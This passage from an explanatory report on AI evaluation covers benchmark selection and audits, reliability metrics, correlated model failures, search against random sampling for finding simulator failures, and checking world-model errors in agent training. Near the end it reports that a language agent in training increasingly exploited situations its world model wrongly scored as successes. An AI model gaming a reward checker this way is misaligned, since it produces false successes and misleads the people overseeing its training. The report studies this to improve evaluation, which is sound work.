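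In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard.

Four people then answered each seed with no aids beyond pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their 1,260 answers were right. The researchers removed the 64 families in which fewer than three people had solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, and variants that changed the task. Finally, they dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, choosing one that the audit had flagged or, if there was none, a redundant one that models found easy.

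People answered 90.8% of the retained seeds correctly. The published counts imply that accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 seeds that passed the human check, before the audit, so the rise from 80.3% came from discarding seeds on which people had done badly. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. The researchers didn't test people on the variants, which make up three quarters of the exam.

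The audit removed nearly half of the families that had passed the human check. Yet the person who reviewed the 248 wrong answers people gave blamed only four on the question or the reference answer. Many of the flaws may have been in variants, which people never saw, or in seeds that people happened to read as the writers intended.

Such audits can change the results considerably. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older tests and inspected every sampled question that at least one model had failed. In eight of the 14 tests for which they could compare error counts, flawed questions or reference answers had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. But some failures were real. In one question, a person who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen. This turns out to be a bad idea because "it got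 full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

### Right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and ran every prompt six times. If a model is right in c of the six runs, its scores are

pass@1 = c/6

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

family pass^4 = the product of pass^4 for the four prompts in a family

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. The first score is the chance that a single attempt is right. The second is the chance that four of the six runs, picked at random, are all right. The second score is 15/15, or 100%, with six right answers, 5/15, or 33%, with five, and zero with three or fewer. Family pass^4 is the chance of 16 right answers, four for each prompt.

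Suppose a model answers three prompts in a family correctly in all six runs, and the fourth in five of them. Its average pass@1 for the family is 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Much of that drop would occur even if a model's results on the four prompts in a family were independent, because all four answers must be right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a pass@1 of 97.5%, which under independence would give a family pass^4 of 0.975⁴, or 90.4%. Its observed family pass^4 was 92.4%. The table gives the same comparison for other models.

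| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Expected for four independent prompts | Observed family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

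If each model had failed either all the prompts in a family or none, family pass^4 would equal pass^4. The observed figures are much closer to what we would expect if the results on different prompts were independent.

Wrong answers account for 95% of failed runs across the 18 models, but refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and its family pass^4 would have been 67.4% without these refusals.

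### An isolated failure or a failure region

Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly in every run. A model that lacked the ability a family tests should, by contrast, fail most of the prompts in that family. The correlation between prompts in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20. At that correlation, a model that fails 5% of all prompts would fail roughly 14% to 24% of the prompts related to one it has failed. Related prompts are therefore a better place to look for further failures than the rest of the exam, but most of them will not produce one.

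This is good evidence against the idea that the best models lack whole abilities such as counting or recognising colours. Kelly and colleagues also point out that these models solved at least 99.3% of families at least once in 16 attempts. That is much weaker evidence, because a model that guessed right a quarter of the time would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for a similar pattern across 24 models. If some models lack a piece of knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that require it all right or all wrong. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. But such a comparison can't detect a gap that all the models share, because they would all fail on the same questions.

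A model can also get three variants right and still have a failure region. In the toy space of tray stories, the model fails when three of the six features have particular values. A variant that changes two features at random keeps all three values only one time in five. The model therefore has about an even chance of getting three such variants right, even though it would fail on 999 scenarios besides the original. Requiring that some model fail on each variant doesn't solve this problem, because a different model may be the one that fails, and for a different reason.

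Testers can avoid the problem if they have an idea of what causes the failure and keep that cause the same in new questions. Vendrow and colleagues read the reasoning behind individual errors, then used a program to generate similar questions. One error was on a question asking which of two events happened second. Three models almost always named the first event instead, and failed on more than 85% of the new questions in this format.

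Another error was on a question about buses for a school trip. The answer was exactly 737, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that "we can't have a fraction of a bus" and rounded up to 738. The model made this mistake more often when the right answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when it was prime, a pattern few testers would have thought to look for.

Results from different models also suggest that something about the individual prompt matters. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 runs on that prompt failed, compared with 11 failed runs on the other three prompts combined. In families that at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of failed runs on average. If each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family, the figure would have been 43%.

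Models may make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that some questions may also just be harder than others. In the First Exam, one source of difficulty was objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. These contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a prompt, and were concentrated in 53 prompts. Overlapping objects could make it harder to count, recognise colours or read. Prompts with such objects may therefore form a failure region that spans the exam's families, since Kelly and colleagues grouped prompts by ability and not by this kind of visual feature.

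Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts it got wrong in only some runs. A model that sometimes answers a prompt correctly probably has the ability but uses it unreliably, unless it is guessing. A prompt that a model gets wrong in every run is a stable counterexample, even when the model solves the related prompts.

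Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were stable. It was right in 97.8% of single attempts, and allowing four attempts raised this only to 97.9%. The remaining 2.1% is about 11 prompts, so even a few wrong reference answers could matter, but they probably explain only a small part of the failures. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers from all 18 models and judged 3% of them possibly right. That is about 170 answers, and two prompts with wrong reference answers could produce that many.

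### Seeing, reading and reasoning

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause. People only spot-checked the results, but a second model assigned the same cause 84% of the time. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

The 73% depends on the mix of prompts, since 58% of them include a picture. But prompts with pictures were also harder for the models. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 for text-only families, and 64% to 89% for families with pictures.

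These errors are weak evidence of how well a model predicts events. In one prompt, the task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. A model that miscounts may still correctly infer from steam that coffee is hot. If that model controlled a robot in a kitchen, it could spill the coffee by getting a mug's position wrong, even though it would have answered a written question about the spill correctly.

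Extra reasoning helped much more on mathematical and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. Many of the low-effort mathematical and symbolic failures therefore don't come from missing knowledge, because the same model succeeds when it reasons more. The visual failures mostly remain at high effort, which is consistent with the model extracting the wrong information from the picture.

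In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle even though the prompt had changed the key condition. GPT-3.5 made the same sort of mistake in Ullman's test with popcorn in a transparent bag. Models from late 2026 thus still had some form of the weakness that Ullman found by hand in 2023. The 8% is a share of wrong answers, not of all altered questions.

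Smaller models also made mistakes when following simple procedures on text, such as reordering or editing it. In 42 of these 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

### What people find hard

People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. On the 315 candidate seeds, people were most accurate on visual questions, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones, at 76%. On the retained seeds, the 18 models scored 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and symbolic ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

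The way the researchers chose the seeds could have produced some of this reversal. In categories where models are strong, a writer may need a fiddly question to make any of them fail, and people without a calculator or word counter will often get it wrong too. An easy question is enough in categories where models are weak. Keeping only questions that some model failed would therefore make people look worst in the categories where models are best, even if how hard a question is for people were otherwise unrelated to how hard it is for models.

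Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided this problem by using six existing tests that had not been filtered this way. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models. In most tests, these estimates had little or no correlation with human-based measures such as school grade or question length. Their correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one mathematics test and −0.08 in another. However, most of these human-based measures are only rough substitutes for how often people get a question wrong.

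In the First Exam, seeds that all four people solved were no easier for models (89% correct) than seeds that exactly three solved (93%). But four answers per seed are too few to separate easy questions from slightly harder ones. If every person had a 90% chance of solving every seed, all four would solve 66% of seeds and exactly three would solve 29%, just by luck.

Testers can't rely on their own sense of which questions are hard to find a model's failures. They need to use the model's answers to guide their search, or draw a sample that includes many questions that seem too easy to ask.

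### New models on old failures

The First Exam is a very small test of common sense. Only four of its 136 families concern commonsense and physical reasoning, and no category is specifically about what people believe. The closest is pragmatic reasoning, which has three families on topics like sarcasm and implied meaning. A model that answered all 16 commonsense and physical prompts correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence, even if the prompts were an independent random sample of such questions.

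The exam's questions aren't a random sample of easy questions, and Kelly and colleagues say that the exam does not represent everyday queries. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 2.2% therefore doesn't measure how often it gets easy questions wrong. If the researchers had reported how many candidate questions they discarded because every model on the panel answered correctly, readers could at least estimate how often the panel failed on the questions these writers came up with.

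The selection is fairer than in Adversarial NLI in one respect, because 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. They couldn't have chosen prompts because those models got them wrong. Models that resemble the panel may still be at a disadvantage, as in the study that ran AFLite with 18 adversaries.

Many of the failures had disappeared in newer models. GPT-5.5, one of the models used to select the seeds in May and June 2026, scored 84.5% on pass@1 and 51.7% on family pass^4. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 92.4%. Selection probably explains only part of GPT-5.5's low score, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't used for selection, did only slightly better, with 87.2% and 54.2%.

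Google opened a public contest along with the exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the contest runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 worth of merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Winning entries may go into future versions of the exam. Those versions would contain questions chosen because newer models got them wrong, so a lower score wouldn't mean that models had become less reliable.

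## Search and random sampling compared on equal budgets

The searches described so far found many failures, but few of the researchers measured what a random sample of the same size would have found. Shi and colleagues made this comparison, giving each method the same number of queries. They tested learned simulators for robot tasks and games, and the program that ran the task or game supplied the true outcome every time, so nobody had to judge whether a scenario was possible or an answer was right. Because they didn't test language models, their results aren't direct evidence about how those models handle spilled tea or false beliefs.

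### A pusher, a block and a goal

In the main test, a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface towards a goal. A neural network takes three video frames and the pusher's next movements as input and predicts how the scene will continue. The researchers convert its final prediction into positions and compare these with where the objects actually end up.

A starting condition is described by six numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the pusher, the block and the goal. Five possible values for each number give 15,625 combinations. The researchers excluded those in which the block starts too close to the pusher or the goal, which left 12,016. Each query runs one starting condition eight times with different random seeds, and its score is the average of the four largest prediction errors.

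Their search method, BASINLENS, works as follows:

1. Test three starting conditions at random.
2. Fit a surrogate, a statistical model that uses the scores so far to estimate the score of every untested condition and the uncertainty of each estimate. List the 16 conditions that look worst, with some extra credit for uncertainty. They may be far from anything tested so far.
3. Take the four worst conditions found so far and list every valid condition that differs from one of them in a single number.
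4. Rank both lists together, relying mainly on the surrogate. Test the condition at the top and return to step 2.

Step 3 resembles the one-feature-at-a-time search through the toy space of tray stories. The surrogate's proposals in step 2 keep the search from getting stuck near the first bad cases it finds. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides the work similarly for language models. It starts from existing benchmark questions, switches between exploring broadly and varying particular cases, and groups the failures into types.

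Shi and colleagues compared BASINLENS with the surrogate alone and with random search. They ran each method 64 times and counted a score of at least 1.60 as a severe failure.

| | Random search | Surrogate alone | BASINLENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a severe failure in 16 queries | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| In 32 queries | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| In 64 queries | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Mean worst score after 64 queries | 1.512 | 1.547 | 1.572 |

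Both searches clearly beat random search at 64 queries. BASINLENS's advantage over the surrogate alone is less certain. In 18 of the 64 paired runs only BASINLENS found a severe failure, and in nine only the surrogate did. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to BASINLENS would occur about 6% of the time. With fewer queries, the surrogate alone was slightly ahead. Most of the gain over random search therefore came from the surrogate, though the one-feature changes may have helped at the largest budget.

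The bottom row shows that the worst condition BASINLENS found was on average only 4% worse than the worst one random search found. This is closer to the small gain of A* over generating stories and keeping the hardest. The success rates differ so much because few conditions reach 1.60. With a threshold of 1.55, random search succeeded in 35.9% of runs and BASINLENS in 71.9%, so the ratio drops from five to two. Searching therefore helps a tester who needs the most extreme failures much more than one who only needs some bad examples.

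The random runs also give a rough estimate of how common severe failures are. If 64 draws have a 10.9% chance of including one, about 0.18% of the starting conditions cause a severe failure, or some 22 of the 12,016. This assumes that every condition on the grid is equally likely. The estimate comes from only seven successful runs, so the true number could easily be 10 or 45. At the estimated rate, random search would need about 440 queries to match the success rate BASINLENS reaches with 64. The same prevalence calculation doesn't work for BASINLENS's success rate.

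### Measuring the worst cases again

The worst error measured in a run is probably too high, whether search or random sampling found it. Suppose 64 conditions all have a true error of 1.2, and chance typically shifts a measurement by about 0.1 in either direction. The highest of the 64 measurements will average about 1.43, but repeat measurements of that condition will average 1.2.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects language-model benchmarks too. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates picking the best of several nearly tied options. Confidence intervals calculated after the choice contained the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should have. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it a form of circular analysis to score models on items chosen using those same models' outputs.

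Shi and colleagues therefore settled on the list of failures before measuring them again. On a smaller grid of 576 starting conditions, they ran the selected conditions with 16 new random seeds. The mean error was 1.311 for conditions from BASINLENS, 1.292 for those from random search, and 1.278 for those from the surrogate alone, compared with 1.186 for the task's default starting condition. The selected conditions still had higher errors than the default, but the three methods hardly differed.

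This doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Thirty-two queries cover almost 6% of such a small grid, which makes random search unusually effective. The averages also count each condition once, even if many runs found it, so they don't reflect how often a method finds the worst condition. Shi and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only.

A failure that recurs with new seeds may still be isolated. To find out whether it belongs to a failure region, the researchers also tested neighbouring conditions, in which one of the six numbers moves by one step. On a grid of 3,510 conditions, they compared three groups of eight: the worst conditions BASINLENS had found, conditions with middling scores, and conditions drawn at random. The mean error was 1.252 around the worst conditions, 0.608 around the middling ones and 0.546 around the random ones. Every neighbourhood in the first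 group had a higher mean error than every neighbourhood in the middling group. With another set of seeds, the difference was smaller, with means of 0.997, 0.653 and 0.648 respectively.

Each average includes the condition at the centre, but one extreme value among that many neighbours can't explain such a large difference. The simulator evidently has failure regions on this task, though how many is less clear, because some of the eight worst conditions may be neighbours of one another. The worst conditions found by random search may lie in the same regions, but the researchers didn't test their neighbours.

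To measure a language model again, a tester would repeat the question and then change one detail of the story. If the model fails on a story about a waiter who tilts a tray with a loosely covered cup, the tester would ask the same question again, then try a slightly smaller tilt or a different drink.

Some of the failures would look odd in a person. In a task with two rooms, moving only the agent's starting point raised the simulator's error in predicting the agent's position from 13 to 89 pixels. After the first few steps, the simulator predicted almost no further movement, although the agent kept going. In another task, an object passed through an opening in a wall, but the simulator predicted it would stay on its original side.

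### Where random sampling kept up

Random search did better in several of the other tests. Shi and colleagues adapted the search to each simulator, so the last column below covers several versions of it. Scores are comparable only within a row because the units differ between rows. Higher scores mean worse failures.

| Test | Result reported | Random search | Surrogate alone | Search with one-feature changes |
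|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, 32 of 431 conditions | Runs that found one of the worst 5% | 82.8% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| Maze, 16 of 480 | Mean worst score | 4.94 | 4.04 | 5.11 |
| Maze, 32 of 480 | Runs that found one of the five worst | 29.7% | 0.8% | 35.9% |
| Breakout, first simulator, 16 of 128 | Mean worst score | 1.69 | 2.32 | 1.82 |
| Pong, first simulator, 16 of 128 | Mean worst score | 2.35 | 2.09 | 2.21 |
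| Breakout, second simulator, 6 of 36 | Mean worst score | 1.4400 | 1.4401 | 1.4400 |
| Pong, second simulator, 6 of 36 | Mean worst score | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Probability largely explains the first row. About 22 of the 431 conditions are among the worst 5%, so 32 random draws have roughly an 82% chance of including at least one. With only eight queries, BASINLENS succeeded in 45.5% of runs and random search in 36.1%, but BASINLENS lost this advantage as the number of draws grew.

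Two variants of BASINLENS reached 96% on the same grid. Both estimated how pairs of features act together, which suggests that the standard version had trouble with failures that depend on combinations. The failure in the toy space is one of these, since it occurs only when three particular values are present at once.

The maze results show that a search can miss the worst conditions. With 32 queries, the surrogate found one of the worst 10% of conditions in 99.2% of runs, slightly more often than random search. Yet it almost never found any of the five worst, while random search found at least one of them in nearly a third of runs. The surrogate apparently kept returning to conditions that were bad but not the worst. A tester who saw only its results would have had no sign that worse conditions existed.

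In the last four rows, which cover two Atari games, random search was best once and the surrogate was best three times, once by a negligible margin. Each method had only four or eight runs, too few to establish which is better. The results also don't support the idea that one-feature changes always help. Shi and colleagues suggest that such changes are most useful when the features have distinct meanings and interact, as the positions of a pusher and a block do, and less useful for a string of similar button presses. They point out that the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

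### Do failures cluster?

A local search can only work if inputs near a failure tend to be bad too. Software testers have studied this for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes many reports that inputs which make a program fail tend to cluster, forming compact blocks or narrow strips more often than scattered points. If so, the neighbours of a harmless input are probably harmless too. Adaptive random testing therefore draws several inputs at random and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests.

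In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) tried the method on 3,727 programs with artificial faults, using nearly ten trillion test cases. For small test sets of a fixed size, it was only slightly more likely than ordinary random testing to find a failure. It was highly inefficient once they counted the time spent calculating distances between test cases. They argue that earlier favourable results came from simulations or from programs that failed unreasonably often.

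The block-pushing grid shows why clustering alone helps little. Each starting condition has at most 12 neighbours one step away. Even if every neighbour of a harmless condition were certain to be harmless, 64 tests would rule out no more than 832 of the 12,016 conditions, or about 7%. Skipping those conditions would barely improve the chance of finding a rare failure.

BASINLENS does better because it also learns from conditions that fall short of a severe failure. If one condition scores 1.4, another nearby may score 1.6, whereas a plain "pass" gives no hint of where to look. Uesato and colleagues had even better clues, from the failures of earlier versions of each agent. Their search typically needed 33 attempts to find a humanoid's fall, compared with 110,000 for random sampling, and five to find a simulated driver's crash, compared with 1,000. However, the search relied on earlier attempts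 made during training, of which the humanoid had 300,000.

Most tests of language models mark answers only as right or wrong, which guides a search less well than a graded score would. Failures also don't always cluster as a tester expects, as the isolated failures in Humanity's First Exam showed. Two scenarios may look alike but differ greatly in whatever makes the model fail.

Two methods given the same number of queries may take different amounts of time. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with an ideal systematic method that never tests the same kind of input twice. When a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of a program's inputs, the ideal method is faster only if each of its tests takes less than 41 milliseconds. Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random testing and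 switching to the systematic method once it is expected to find more errors per unit of time.

With everyday stories, the main constraint is usually the time a person needs to check the answers, and the computing time for a surrogate hardly matters. Comparing the two methods by number of queries is then reasonably fair, unless the search has to repeat every question to estimate the model's confidence.

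### Large errors and costly errors

Searches usually look for the largest error, but a large error may do no harm. Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes for carrying tea, and its world model wrongly predicts that the tea will stay in the cup on both. The model has made two mistakes, but they don't affect the outcome because the tea would spill on either route. If the model is wrong about only one route, the robot may take the one where the tea spills.

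Shi and colleagues tested this with two controllers for the block task. Both chose from movement plans generated in the same way, but one used the learned simulator's predictions and the other used the true outcomes. The gap between their scores measures how much the simulator's errors hurt performance. On a scale where 1 means the block reaches the goal, the gap was 0.443 for starting conditions with the largest prediction errors, 0.471 for those with middling errors and 0.328 for random ones. Each group had only four starting conditions, so the order of the first two means little, but the largest prediction errors did not clearly hurt performance the most.

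*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied the question with a language model as the world model. The agent, also a language model, learns to use a practice shopping site called WebShop, where it must buy a product that meets every requirement in a request. The world model writes the pages the agent sees and predicts whether the purchase succeeds. Replaying the agent's clicks on WebShop itself gives the true result, but doing so for every attempt would defeat the purpose of simulating.

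The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training strengthens the behaviour in the attempts that did better than the rest. Leaving aside a correction for length, the learning signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

where rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If all eight attempts have the same result, every signal is zero.

In one task, the agent had to buy grey shorts with particular features. It failed in all eight attempts, but the world model marked them all as successes. Correcting these eight errors doesn't change the signals, which are zero whether all eight attempts are marked as successes or as failures. In another task, the agent had to buy a seasoning for meat or seafood, and the world model marked one attempt as a success even though the agent had bought a children's protein shake. Correcting that single error changes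 the signal for buying the shake from 0.24 to −1.64, and shifts the signals of the eight attempts by 0.82 on average.

Harmless errors like those in the shorts task were rare. Mao and colleagues replayed 9,216 attempts in 1,152 groups and found at least one wrong result in 434 groups. Correcting the errors changed the learning signal in 422 of those groups.

The agent also acted as a kind of adversarial search, because training rewarded it for anything the world model accepted. After the agent had trained for 30 rounds in the simulator, the world model wrongly marked 37 of its 1,024 attempts as successes. After 75 rounds, the world model wrongly marked 131 attempts at the same tasks as successes. The world model had not changed, but the agent had moved towards situations that the world model misjudged.

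### Choosing what to check

Mao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which groups of eight attempts to replay on the real site. Random checks cover groups picked regardless of their contents. Error-seeking checks cover the groups in which a simple text classifier predicts the most wrong results. Decision-relevant checks cover the groups in which correcting the results would probably change the learning signal most. To estimate that change, a program uses the classifier's probabilities to draw 128 possible sets of true results and averages the change in the signal across them.

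The last two rules often select the same groups. In one comparison, each selected 38 groups, 30 of which were the same. They differ mainly on groups like the one with the shorts, where every result is probably wrong in the same way.

The researchers continued training from the same partly trained agent with each rule and tested it on 200 shopping tasks:

| Share of groups checked | Random checks | Error-seeking checks | Decision-relevant checks |
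|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 25% | 53.5% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 58.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% |

Random checks led at the smallest budget, decision-relevant checks at the middle one, and error-seeking checks at the largest. The same type of check led at each budget on a second set of 500 tasks, though error-seeking checks led by only 0.2 points at the largest.

However, each figure comes from a single training run. With random checks, the agent did much better when the researchers checked 12.5% of the groups than when they checked 25%. More correct information is unlikely to have made training that much worse, so results probably vary by several points between runs by chance. The lead of random checks at 12.5% is therefore weak evidence that they are better when few groups are checked, and the 7.5-point lead of decision-relevant checks at 25% probably overstates their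 advantage.

Three further runs per rule, all starting from an untrained agent and checking a quarter of the groups, give a more reliable comparison. The average success rate was 63.7% with decision-relevant checks, 61.2% with random ones and 60.7% with error-seeking ones. Decision-relevant checks had the highest success rate in every run. Error-seeking checks, which target the most likely errors, did no better than random ones. With a different way of processing the rewards, decision-relevant checks also beat random ones at all three budgets, by 1.5 to 5 points, though again with one run each.

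These budgets count only the checks made during training. The classifier had already learned from 13,248 attempts that the researchers had replayed on the real site, which took up to 99,197 actions. Random checks needed no such preparation and used 35,629 actions in a full training run. The researchers can reuse the classifier in later runs without repeating the replays, and far fewer attempts may be enough to train it. In one run, a classifier trained on 1,024 attempts, which took at most 7,686 actions to replay, led to a success rate of 64.5%, compared with 61.5% for random checks.
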